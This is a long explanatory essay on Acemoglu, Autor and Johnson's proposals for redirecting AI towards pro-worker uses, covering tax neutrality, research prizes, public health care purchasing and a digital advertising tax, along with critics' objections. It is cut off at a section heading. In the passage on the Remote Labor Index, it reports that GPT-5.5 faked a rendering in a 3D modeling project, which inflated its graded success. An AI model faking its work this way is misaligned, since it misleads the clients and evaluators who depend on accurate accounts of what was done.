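# Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's policy proposals for redirecting AI

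## Why Acemoglu and Johnson want to redirect AI

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2024 they shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with James Robinson for research on why some nations prosper and others do not. Acemoglu has spent years measuring the effect on wages of automation, the use of machines or software for tasks people used to do. Johnson was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007 and 2008. They often write about AI with David Autor, an MIT labor economist who studies how computers and foreign competition have changed American jobs.

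Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is about the direction of technology, meaning what companies and researchers design it to do, rather than how fast it advances. For example, a company can build a language model into software that replaces call-center staff, or into software that helps an electrician trace a rare fault. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they argue that technology is moving too far towards automation, surveillance, data collection and advertising. They do not want to ban any of these, but they think too much innovation goes into replacing and watching workers and too little into giving them new things to do. They want government to change the incentives and leave the inventing to private companies.

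### From the book to the nine policy directions

The book targeted the technology industry itself. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which the three economists direct, highlights the book's call to break up the largest technology companies, and Acemoglu has cited its final chapter for a tax on digital advertising. A few months later, in September 2023, the memo *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2023) listed the five federal policies they considered most important, and neither idea was among them. The five were equal tax rates on employing people and on owning equipment or algorithms, limits on workplace surveillance, research funding, a center of AI expertise inside government, and expert advice on which AI tools public schools and health programs should adopt.

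In his *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee in November 2023, Acemoglu (2023) offered six ideas. He kept equal taxes, research funding and limits on surveillance, brought back the advertising tax and antitrust action, and added property rights for people over their data. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative then published a brief on the advertising tax, *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024).

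The fullest list dates from February 2026, when Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) set out nine policy directions in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution. The advertising tax is again absent, and they do not explain why. They mention digital advertising only as one of the profit sources that discourage dominant firms from building other kinds of tools. The two new directions are to loosen occupational licensing and to legally protect workers whose expertise companies use to train AI.

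| Proposal | Memo, September 2023 | Testimony, November 2023 | Paper, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labor and machines | yes | yes | yes |
| Public research funding | yes | yes | yes, with prize competitions |
| AI experts inside government | yes | no | yes |
| Steering AI through public health care and education | advice on which tools to adopt | as fields for research | purchasing and reimbursement |
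| Limits on workplace surveillance | yes | yes | yes |
| Worker voice in how employers use AI | yes | no | yes |
| Rights over data or expertise | no | property rights over data | protection of expertise |
| Antitrust action | no | yes | yes |
| Digital advertising tax | no | yes | no |
| Looser occupational licensing | no | no | yes |

### What counts as pro-worker AI

In 2023 the three economists mostly wrote of "human-complementary" AI. By 2026 they had settled on "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This definition is stricter than it looks because they think expertise is valuable only when it is both needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Controllers earn more because their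 job takes years of training, while almost any adult can learn the guard's job in three days.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types by their effects on expertise and on the labor share, which is the part of national income, or of an industry's value-added, that goes to workers. Most of their examples come from electrical work. A labor-augmenting technology makes workers better at tasks they already do. For example, an electrician who replaces a hand tool with an electric cable stripper strips more cable per hour. The worker's expertise becomes more useful, but the extra output can also lower the price of the work. An installer who completes 20 percent more work at a price 25 percent lower brings in 10 percent less. The labor share hardly changes, because people and machines divide the tasks as before. A capital-augmenting technology improves the machine itself, as a lighter,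 faster model of the stripper does. Its effects on expertise and the labor share are much the same.

A robot that installs cable by itself is an example of automation. It raises output per hour, but it leaves the installers' knowledge of cable installation worth little, whatever they do next. Labor's share of the industry's income falls because machines do tasks that people used to do. The damage depends on which tasks are automated. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

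Technology that creates new tasks has the opposite effect. Ethernet networks, fiber-optic cable and lighting that responds to people in a room made wiring buildings far more complicated. Electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain systems that had not existed before. Demand for expertise rose, people did a larger part of the total work, and the labor share increased.

The paper's example of expertise-leveling technology is the pulse oximeter, a small device that reads blood oxygen. It lets a medical technician do what once took someone to draw blood, a laboratory worker to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the others lose some of their scarcity value unless they can move on to harder work, so the labor share could rise or fall.

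Only technology that creates new tasks counts as unambiguously pro-worker, because other technologies may leave some workers worse off or automate their tasks. The paper's clearest example is an imaginary tool that trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. Almost nobody does that job yet, so the newly trained mechanics would not undercut existing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such a tool may be rare, but they have good historical evidence that new work matters. Autor and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that more than 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

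Even for new tasks, "unambiguously" is too strong. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the paper itself treats these low-paid jobs as closer to more work than to new expertise. Since 1980 much new work has appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which many of the factory and office workers displaced by automation could not get.

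Most of the real tools in the paper also do not meet the strict standard. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halves the time engineers spend on a maintenance report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to raise wages but have no wage data, and they note that it may let less experienced technicians compete with more experienced ones.

The definition is hardest to apply to Empowerment Companion and Amazon Flex, two tools that Acemoglu and colleagues guess differ little technically. A start-up built Empowerment Companion with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. The tool guides custodial workers through their shifts. It reads the work orders, prompts each worker with the next task, suggests how to remove a grease stain, and uses computer vision to check that the job meets the contract. Amazon Flex is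 the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker and Amazon Flex not. They say the difference is "intention rather than technology", since Empowerment Companion supports a worker's autonomy while Amazon Flex apparently serves central control.

Empowerment Companion already audits the people who use it, and an employer could make the audit stricter without rewriting much code. Acemoglu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether employers will find it more profitable to use the tool this way. A funding agency that examined only the software could therefore subsidize a surveillance system by mistake. To avoid this, it would have to set conditions on how the tool is used, such as who sees the audit results and whether managers may fire people based on them.

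### The argument for intervention

The case for public policy holds only if people can steer AI, pro-worker uses are feasible and valuable, firms and developers supply too few of them, and policy can make up the shortfall. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

Acemoglu's argument that AI can be steered is an analogy with earlier technology. In his testimony he pointed out that automation was also rapid in the three decades after the Second World War, but new tasks for workers arrived alongside it and wages rose across the population. After 1980, new tasks did not keep pace with automation. He estimates that automation accounts for more than half, and perhaps three quarters, of the rise in American wage inequality. That estimate measures the effect of earlier machines and software, but it does not show whether people could have steered them elsewhere. He acknowledged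 that computers may naturally lend themselves to automation. He thinks it more likely that people chose this direction, because technology has responded where institutions favored workers and because the productivity gains from computers have been disappointing.

Experiments support the claim that pro-worker AI is feasible. In their 2023 memo, Acemoglu and colleagues cite Sida Peng and colleagues, who found that programmers with an AI assistant finished a task about 56 percent faster, and Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who found that ChatGPT improved writing most among the weakest writers. In customer service, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond estimated a productivity gain of about 14 percent, and new agents with the tool reached in three months a level that used to take ten. These findings are solid evidence about speed and quality, but they provide little evidence about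 pay. The results for weaker writers and new agents also look like expertise-leveling, which the 2026 paper no longer treats as clearly pro-worker, so the evidence that first made pro-worker AI attractive supports this stricter version less well.

According to the 2026 paper, a market failure can keep firms from buying such tools even if the tools would help them produce more. In a market failure, private incentives lead to a worse result for society than is attainable. This one begins with rents, the economists' term for pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm earns $100 from a product and pays its specialists $60, which is $20 more than they could get from another employer. The owners keep $40. A machine that makes the specialists replaceable lowers output to $95 but cuts pay to $45. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, the owners now keep $50, a gain of $10, even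 though the machine made the firm less productive. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism has empirical support. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2026 that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents, which lowers workers' earnings.

AI developers also have reasons to favor automation. The leading companies have learned to build and sell automation software, and start-ups that hope to sell to them or be acquired by them follow their lead. The field also aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Acemoglu and colleagues regard this ambition as an ideology that draws talent and money away from tools for workers.

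These arguments explain why pro-worker AI could be undersupplied, but it is much less certain that it is. The three economists write that there are no authoritative estimates, and they rely on anecdotal evidence and their own "informal assessment". Acemoglu's testimony adds the empirical finding that workplaces with tasks suited to AI adopted it first in the late 2010s and cut their hiring, but this predates generative AI. The paper also considers explanations other than market failure. Pro-worker tools may be less profitable, or they may be immature, in which case the market should catch up. The Hamilton Project abstract nonetheless states without qualification that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), the working-paper version, says that market failures "may lead to" it, which fits the evidence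 better.

Acemoglu's favorite comparison for correcting the shortfall through policy is clean energy. In Tony Ditta's summary for the Harvard Kennedy School, markets can get the direction of innovation wrong as well as the amount, and public support for green technology corrects the direction. The comparison helps only up to a point, because officials can measure the carbon a power plant emits but nobody has a comparable way to measure expertise. Acemoglu does not expect government to manage alone. At the paper's launch, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), he called for a collective effort and stressed that researchers inside the industry would have to change their priorities.

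### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans responded to the paper in early 2026 by saying that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and doubted that anyone did. He argued that expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, and that a tool that expands what workers can do makes it less scarce. The definition's two requirements therefore work against each other. His best example is education, since teaching everyone to read reduced the premium for literacy, and nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Under the paper's categories, though, education is expertise-leveling and so does not count as pro-worker.

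He also doubted that anyone can sort technologies in advance. An AI aid for teachers might create new and more demanding work for them, or it might lower their pay by letting more people teach. He thought economists should start with what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. He saw no clear link between any such failure and the nine directions, which he called a "laundry list".

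The charge of contradiction goes too far, and the paper contains most of the answer to it. Capability and scarcity can rise together when demand is new, as when mechanics learn to service spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that newcomers will eventually compete with these mechanics too, but they are less worried about that. They also say that a technology can be good for society without meeting their definition of "pro-worker". Their licensing proposal would encourage expertise-leveling by letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. "Pro-worker" therefore cannot be the only test for public support, since they themselves favor measures that do not pass it.

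Gans is partly right about market failure. The paper identifies harms that firms do not pay for, such as the early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse that mass job loss contributes to. These are close to his pollution example, but they appear in a separate discussion of inequality rather than in the section on market failure. The market failures are also only loosely linked to the proposed remedies. The clearest link involves the tax code, which the economists say burdens labor more heavily than machines and so directly distorts a price. It is much harder to say which failure a government AI advisory office would correct, or by how much.

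### If AI can soon do the work alone

Tools and training for workers take years to produce benefits, so the whole program is less valuable if AI will soon do most expert work without workers. Acemoglu told the Senate in 2023 that he did not think AGI feasible within several decades. By February 2026, he, Autor and Johnson called AGI distant but conceded that they could not definitively reject the opposite view.

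They also expected AI to do better as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work, because it makes unpredictable mistakes. A tool that replaces an expert has to work almost flawlessly almost all the time, but one that assists an expert can be useful without being infallible, as a stethoscope is in making a diagnosis.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how far AI gets alone by giving AI agents real freelance projects. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the test uses 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields from architecture to video animation, with a median of 11.5 hours of work for a human professional. Human reviewers compare each result with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent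 of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, helped by a larger budget and a second agent that criticized the work and sent it back for correction. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The success rate rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, with most of the increase coming after the three economists published their paper.

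The result undercuts the claim that automation needs near-perfect performance. Someone who orders a floor plan can reject a bad one and try again. Where checking is easy, an agent that succeeds on two projects in five can take over a good deal of paid work. But checking is often hard. 新智元 reports that in the July round, AI graders overstated the success rate of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. GPT-5.5 had faked a rendering in a 3D modeling project, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Some of the expertise that AI displaces may be needed again to inspect what AI produces, which is close to the collaboration that Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind.

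Other evidence is less favorable to full automation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found that Fable 5.2 was strong only at its high-effort setting, which is very expensive. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as a file, so it provides little evidence about nurses, teachers and electricians, the focus of most of the paper's hopes. It is still true, though only narrowly, that AI cannot yet automate most expert work, even in freelance projects. The stronger claim that full automation of much expert work is a distant prospect now seems open to doubt for work done on a computer.

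Acemoglu and colleagues have a reply that does not depend on their forecast. People can invoke the imminent arrival of AGI against almost any long-term investment, including a worker's own training. They think it foolish to treat that future as certain, and want policy to prepare for several futures, many of them without AGI. This seems right, since a government that skipped such investments and then found that AGI was decades off would have wasted those decades. But the reply defends the program as insurance, which is worth buying only at a reasonable price. The faster AI improves, the stronger the case for measures that bring benefits within a few years over those that need a generation of retrained workers. The program also does not cover every outcome. The three economists accept that labor would lose its scarcity value if a tool let anyone do anything without expertise. Of their nine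 directions, only legal protection for workers' expertise might still bring people an income in that economy.

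## Equal taxes on workers and machines, and public funding for AI that helps workers

Tax neutrality means that a company faces the same effective tax rate whether it employs a person or invests in equipment or software. The effective rate is the tax rate on an extra unit of labor or investment after deductions and allowances. In his 2023 testimony, Acemoglu put the rate at 25 to 30 percent for labor and about 5 percent for equipment and computers.

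Suppose a task costs 100 before tax if a worker does it and 120 if software does it. A 28 percent tax raises the worker's cost to 128, and a 5 percent tax raises the software's cost to 126. The company picks the software, although the software uses more resources. If the two tax rates were equal, at any level, the worker would be cheaper.

With the unequal rates, the company would choose software at any pre-tax cost up to about 122. But if the software cost only 60, the company would choose it under equal rates too. Equal taxes therefore discourage only automation that saves little or nothing, which Acemoglu calls "so-so automation". If AI becomes far cheaper than people at most tasks, equal taxes will do little to slow its adoption.

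### How large the gap is

The rates in the testimony come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). The paper starts with the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10 percent for people below the top 5 percent of earners. It also accounts for workers valuing a dollar of employer benefits at only about 65 cents. The resulting effective tax rate on labor, averaged over all pay including untaxed benefits, is 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent if one counts the public benefits that people lose when they find work.

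For equipment and software, they compared the return an investment must earn before tax with the return investors keep. They did this separately for different types of business, and for purchases financed with shares and with debt, then averaged the results. The effective tax rate was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

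A company normally deducts the cost of a machine over several years, but a full write-off lets it deduct the whole cost at once. If a machine costs $100 and brings in $110 a year later, and the corporate tax is 21 percent, the write-off saves the company $21 immediately, so it puts up only $79. It later pays tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is 10 percent more than $79 and the same return it would earn with no corporate tax. Companies already deduct wages immediately, so a full write-off treats machines the same way as wages under the corporate tax. The remaining gap between taxes on workers and machines comes from the payroll and income taxes on workers' pay.

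Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo then used a model in which firms assign each task to people or machines, and looked for the tax rates that would make people best off without losing revenue. The best rates were 18.2 percent for labor and 26.7 percent for capital. Labor's rate is lower because they assumed that employment would be too low even without taxes. With these rates, employment would be 4.02 percent higher than under the tax system of the 2010s, and the labor share would be 0.78 percentage points higher. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent of consumption.

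The simulated reform closest to equal rates taxes capital at 20 percent and labor at 21.1 percent, and raises as much revenue as the actual tax system of the 2010s. Compared with that system, it increases employment by about 2.5 percent and the labor share by almost half a percentage point. These results are a better guide to the effect of equal rates than the 4 percent employment gain in the study's abstract.

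### Three ways to close it

Acemoglu suggested to the Senate that the government could reduce or eliminate payroll taxes, allow smaller deductions for capital income, or raise corporate income taxes. The 2020 study favors lower payroll taxes. In its model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government about $163,000 for each extra job. Labor tax cuts of the same total size would have cost about $46,000 per job. But payroll taxes pay for Social Security and much of Medicare, so the government would have to replace that revenue.

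Taxing software more heavily would raise its cost by less than the example with the worker suggests. The example applies the tax to the whole cost of the software, but the study's rate applies only to the return after depreciation. Software loses about 23 percent of its value each year, and investors want a return of around 4 percent. On these figures, raising the rate on software from 5 percent to labor's 25.5 percent would make it only about 4 percent more expensive to use. The tax on labor, by contrast, applies to almost everything a worker costs.

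Raising the corporate tax rate would do little to narrow the gap between taxes on workers and machines unless Congress also cut back the write-off. If the rate in the machine example were 35 percent, the company would put up $65 and keep $71.50, which is still a 10 percent return. A higher rate would even make the interest deduction more valuable to a company that borrows to buy the machine.

### Robot taxes and AI taxes

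Under neutral taxes, companies still automate wherever machines are really cheaper. A special tax on robots or AI would discourage automation even in those cases. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo do not propose a tax on all robots, and note that the best policy may subsidize machines in tasks they do much better than people.

They consider a narrower automation tax in case the best tax rates are politically impossible. It would add about 10 percent to the cost of using machines in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage. In the model, employment is 1.14 percent higher with this tax, labor's share of income grows by 1.93 points, and output hardly changes.

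Two economists who commented on the study doubted that an automation tax could work. Lawrence Katz pointed out that tax law can separate software from buildings, but that one program may help workers while another in the same category replaces them. Eric Zwick expected companies to avoid the tax by relabeling what they buy. A consulting industry already existed to reclassify parts of buildings so that they qualified for faster write-offs. Acemoglu agreed that the tax's practicality needed more thought. He said that if it proved impractical, cutting payroll taxes and the excessive subsidy to capital would still help, which is close to what he later proposed to the Senate.

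### Objections to taxing capital more

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in its commentary *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) that a country that suppresses such technology will lose investment, production and jobs to countries that do not. ITIF adds that about 66 percent of workers who had lost a long-held job were employed again when the government surveyed them. The Tax Foundation similarly argues that self-checkout machines free cashiers to do other productive work. These are good arguments against a robot tax but weaker against taxing workers and machines equally, which would not discourage self-checkout where it saves real resources.

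Evidence on how companies responded to the write-offs is a more serious challenge. Zwick cited research by Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, who found that employment was about 2 percent higher in counties that benefited heavily from the write-offs than in those that benefited little. Another study he cited found that firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Katz mentioned French research in which automation increased employment, even for less-skilled workers, in industries that face foreign competition.

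This evidence does not contradict the model, in which the capital tax cuts also raised employment, by about 1 percent. In the model, labor tax cuts would have created more jobs for the same money, which none of these studies tests. But the study that presents the model offers little direct evidence that tax rates change how much companies automate, as Olivier Blanchard complained when economists discussed it at Brookings.

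Optimal-tax theory has often recommended little or no tax on capital, because people may save less or move their money abroad. The best rate depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to taxes. The 2020 study assumes that the supply grows by 0.65 percent when investors keep 1 percent more of their return. Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14 percent. Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent, not 27. Acemoglu replied that models with an unlimited response are very special and that the best estimates are around 0.7 percent, though he admitted they are uncertain.

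The study also cites Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning, who re-examined the classic argument for not taxing capital. They found that if the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic, the government in the model eventually saves enough to stop taxing labor as well, so this result doesn't support taxing labor heavily and capital lightly. Even Hall's 10 percent is twice the rate the study found after 2017.

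The size of the gap also depends on how economists measure it. The Congressional Budget Office had reported higher rates on capital, mainly because it left out temporary write-offs and used the official corporate tax rate rather than the rate companies actually pay. Zwick noted that a write-off only postpones tax, so estimates based on tax revenue may exaggerate how much companies save. The study also counts the whole payroll tax as a burden on labor, although workers earn a Social Security pension by paying it. Zwick thought the general direction of the results was more reliable than the exact numbers, which seems right.

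AI raises a further problem because many companies rent it. A company that pays a monthly fee for a language model deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages, so smaller write-offs would affect it only if its AI provider passed on higher costs.

### What has changed since 2025

Congress has since moved away from taxing workers and machines equally. A law President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 made the 100 percent write-off permanent for qualifying property acquired after January 19, 2025, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). The write-off had been shrinking and would have disappeared in 2027, as Weaver's *Business Tax Provisions* explains. Brookings had highlighted reducing the write-off as one of the main fixes in its summary of the 2020 study.

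The same law lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, including software development costs, according to Grant Thornton's *Full expensing of domestic research permanent under OBBBA*. It also loosened the limit on interest deductions, Leddy reports in *R&E Provisions in the New Tax Act*. Some large companies may benefit less because the research deduction can affect what they owe under the corporate alternative minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* (2026). The study's 5 percent estimate already assumed a full write-off, so it is probably still a reasonable guide for equipment and software that qualify.

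In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues repeat the call for equal rates in a single paragraph, without saying which taxes should change. The economist Raghuram Rajan made a more specific proposal in September 2026, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. Rajan notes that American companies pay Social Security contributions for workers but not for AI. He suggests a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that providers often charge for. The tax would start low and rise gradually. He admits that payments to foreign providers would be harder to track.

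Rajan's tax would narrow the gap, and it would apply to rented AI, which smaller write-offs mostly don't affect. But AI that assists electricians uses tokens just as AI that replaces call-center staff does, so the tax would not steer companies towards pro-worker AI. His other idea, a tax credit for companies that train employees, might do more for workers. Companies could use a third of the credit for each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another company.

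Acemoglu has also become more open to taxing wealth. He told Fortune (2026) in February that the United States may need wealth taxes because of its huge wealth gap. His argument is about inequality, and such taxes might do little to equalize taxes on workers and machines. The 2020 study called them a less direct way to correct the tax code, because a tax on rich people's assets does not necessarily make machines more expensive to use.

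### Grants and prizes

Equal taxes would remove one reason to automate, but they would not create tools that nobody is building, so Acemoglu and colleagues also propose public funding. The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they consider "surely enough money to move the needle". But that figure covers all federal AI research, so only part of it could go to tools for workers. They acknowledge that frontier research has moved to private companies, which hired almost 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

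Grants look most useful for research on how people and AI work together. Some combinations of a person and an AI do better than either would alone, but others do worse. An AI tool can also stop people from learning. All companies could use good research on these problems, so it is reasonable for government to fund it.

In his testimony, Acemoglu suggested a new agency to coordinate this work, perhaps called the "National Institutes of Computing" after the National Institutes of Health. He also pointed to DARPA, the US defense research agency, which used investments and competitions to advance self-driving cars and dexterous robots. These examples show that public competitions can speed up a field, but both technologies automate work, so the examples don't show that competitions can also steer a field towards helping workers.

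The 2026 paper recommends DARPA-style prizes because ordinary public funding can interfere with the competition that separates good ideas from bad ones. With a prize, government sets a goal and lets competitors decide how to reach it. Judging a contest for pro-worker AI would be harder than judging a race between self-driving cars. The contest might test how accurately nurses diagnose patients with each tool, but this would not show whether the tool made their expertise more valuable. Politics is another obstacle. China lets most of the companies it subsidizes in this way fail, and Acemoglu and colleagues are not sure that American politics could tolerate that.

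### Health care, education and licensing

Government has more influence as a customer. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programs, mainly Medicare and Medicaid, paid $2.1 trillion of it, or 43 percent. Public money also pays for 92 percent of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues call the public the majority stakeholder in both sectors. That is an exaggeration for health care, but the government's share is still large enough to influence companies that sell software to hospitals.

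They suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could change their reimbursement rules, for example to cover care from nurse practitioners who use AI tools. This would give clinics a reason to buy such tools and developers a reason to make them. Officials would need to understand the technology well enough to set sensible goals, so the paper also proposes an AI advisory division to help agencies across the federal government.

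Acemoglu and Johnson cite as precedent a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. About 10 percent of hospitals had such records before the law, and nearly all had them less than a decade later. This is strong evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but much weaker evidence that government can make the technology good for its users, because a hospital counts as an adopter whether or not its records help the nurses.

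Looser occupational licensing belongs with these proposals because a better tool does little to help a nurse practitioner who is not legally allowed to do the work. The American Medical Association has resisted giving nurse practitioners more authority for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that licensing generally reduces competition and raises prices, with mixed effects on quality at best. They ask policymakers to give the problem attention but do not propose a particular reform. Most licensing rules are state laws, so Medicare could offer to pay for care that some states do not allow nurse practitioners to provide.

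### Can officials pick the right technologies?

Free-market critics doubt that government can direct innovation at all. *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the history of technology is full of wrong predictions, and that Acemoglu and Johnson never explain why theirs would be better. The reviewer asks how developers could have used the same advances in data and AI to produce Airbnb, which their book praises, but not Kronos, an employee-scheduling program it condemns.

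*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that planners lack the knowledge to foresee effects like those of cash machines on bank tellers. The machines seemed likely to eliminate tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. The institute would rather have government support training, competition and safety nets.

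Acemoglu and Johnson have tried to limit what officials would decide. According to Reason, they deny in the book that they want traditional industrial policy and say they want to identify broad classes of technology with better social consequences. In the 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues do not expect the federal government to become a leading developer of AI for schools and health care, or to dictate exactly how people use it.

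These limits address only part of the objection. Officials who set the goal of a prize or approve a grant still have to guess which tools will help workers, and the example of bank tellers shows how easily they could guess wrong. The objection is much weaker against equal taxes, which leave the choice of technology to companies. It is also weaker in health care, where Medicare has to decide what to pay for whether or not it wants to influence technology. Medicare could pay for a few AI tools on a trial basis, compare what happens to patients, staffing and wages, and stop paying for the tools that do not help.

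## A tax on digital advertising and limits on large technology firms

Equal taxes and public funding would change what employers buy and what researchers study, but not how some of the largest AI developers make money. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earn most of their revenue from advertising. Acemoglu and Johnson blame this business model for much of the harm social media does, and think it also diverts innovation from tools that help people.

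### From advertisements to the direction of AI

Acemoglu and Johnson set out their argument for the tax in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, which the Network Law Review published in spring 2024. A platform that sells advertisements earns more the longer people stay on it. Outrage, envy and fear keep people there, so the platform gains by promoting hate speech and sensational news. AI makes this more effective because it can tailor the content and the advertisements to each person. The profits draw engineers and investment towards capturing attention and collecting data, and give a few companies the means to buy or crowd out anyone with a different idea.

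The claim that social media harms its users has the better evidence. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, who found that Donald Trump's anti-Muslim tweets led to more hate crimes against Muslims. They also cite Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, whose work suggests that many active users would prefer that a platform did not exist but stay on it for fear of missing out. Neither study compares a platform funded by advertising with one funded by subscriptions. A subscription service also has to keep its customers, and angry content might help it do so. Acemoglu told the Senate that the evidence on AI was "not conclusive", though he thought it reasonable to expect more manipulation.

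An experiment on Facebook found little direct harm from advertisements. Facebook kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random group of users for years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, then measured how much people would have to be paid to give up the service. The median was about $32 a month, with no significant difference between people who saw ads and people who did not. The sample of about 53,000 was large enough to rule out that ads lowered the median value by more than 10 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study. A bigger limitation is that people without ads still used a Facebook designed to sell ads, so the experiment cannot show what the service would be like if Meta earned its money in another way.

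The claim about the direction of AI is much weaker. Acemoglu and Johnson do not estimate how much research advertising diverts from better uses. Advertising profits also paid for Google's work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, including those that might help an electrician. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses mainly on subscriptions and fees from companies, yet they also sell software that automates work, so a technology company that gives up advertising may automate more.

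Acemoglu testified that services funded by advertising can grow very quickly, which often crowds out services that depend on subscriptions or donations. This narrower point is easier to accept. A tax could help those alternatives compete, whether or not any of them helps workers.

### A model of misleading advertisements

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) later made the mathematical case for the tax in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*. In their model, a platform offers entertainment and shows ads for a firm's product. The product suits only some users, and an ad gives each user a hint about whether it suits them. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate this, perhaps because they do not realize how closely the platform has targeted them.

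Let q be the share of people whom the product suits. An ad looks good to these people with probability φ₁, and to everyone else with probability φ₀. After seeing an ad that looks good, a sophisticated user believes that the product suits her with probability

φ₁q / [φ₁q + φ₀(1 − q)].

A naive user applies the same formula with too low a value of φ₀. Suppose the product suits half of all people, φ₁ is 80 percent and φ₀ is 40 percent, but naive users think φ₀ is only 10 percent. After a good-looking ad, sophisticated users put the chance that the product suits them at 67 percent, and naive users put it at 89 percent. After a bad-looking ad, sophisticated users put it at 25 percent and naive users at 18 percent. Since 60 percent of users see a good-looking ad, the average belief among sophisticated users stays at 50 percent. Among naive users it rises to about 61 percent, although the product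 is no better than before.

Demand in the model rises in proportion to these beliefs. Ads therefore help sophisticated users choose but do not raise total sales to them, so all the extra sales come from naive users. If ads mislead often enough, the platform profits most by showing naive users so many ads that they are barely willing to stay. The firm also raises its price, which sophisticated users pay too. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist.

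More competition does not solve the problem. Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until the price equaled their costs. But ads give people different impressions of the two products, so each firm can charge more. Rival platforms show fewer ads than a monopoly would, but they still make each ad as manipulative as they can.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when a platform relies on ads, a flat tax on its advertising revenue improves welfare if the rate is high enough. The tax pushes the platform towards subscriptions. They do not estimate how high the rate must be, so their result does not particularly support the 50 percent rate that Acemoglu and Johnson propose. The best feasible policy in the model keeps some ads because they carry useful information. It taxes only ads beyond a certain level and subsidizes both the product and free access to the platform.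 A flat tax is cruder than this policy but much easier to collect.

The model and the 2024 article support the tax for different reasons. In the model, users overpay for things that may not suit them, while the article is mostly about extremism and mental health. The model also fits search engines poorly, as its authors acknowledge, because people who search mainly want an answer and usually cannot choose between plans. Search is the largest part of Alphabet's advertising business, and Acemoglu and Johnson expected Alphabet to take about 42 percent of the world's digital advertising revenue in 2024.

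### How the tax would work

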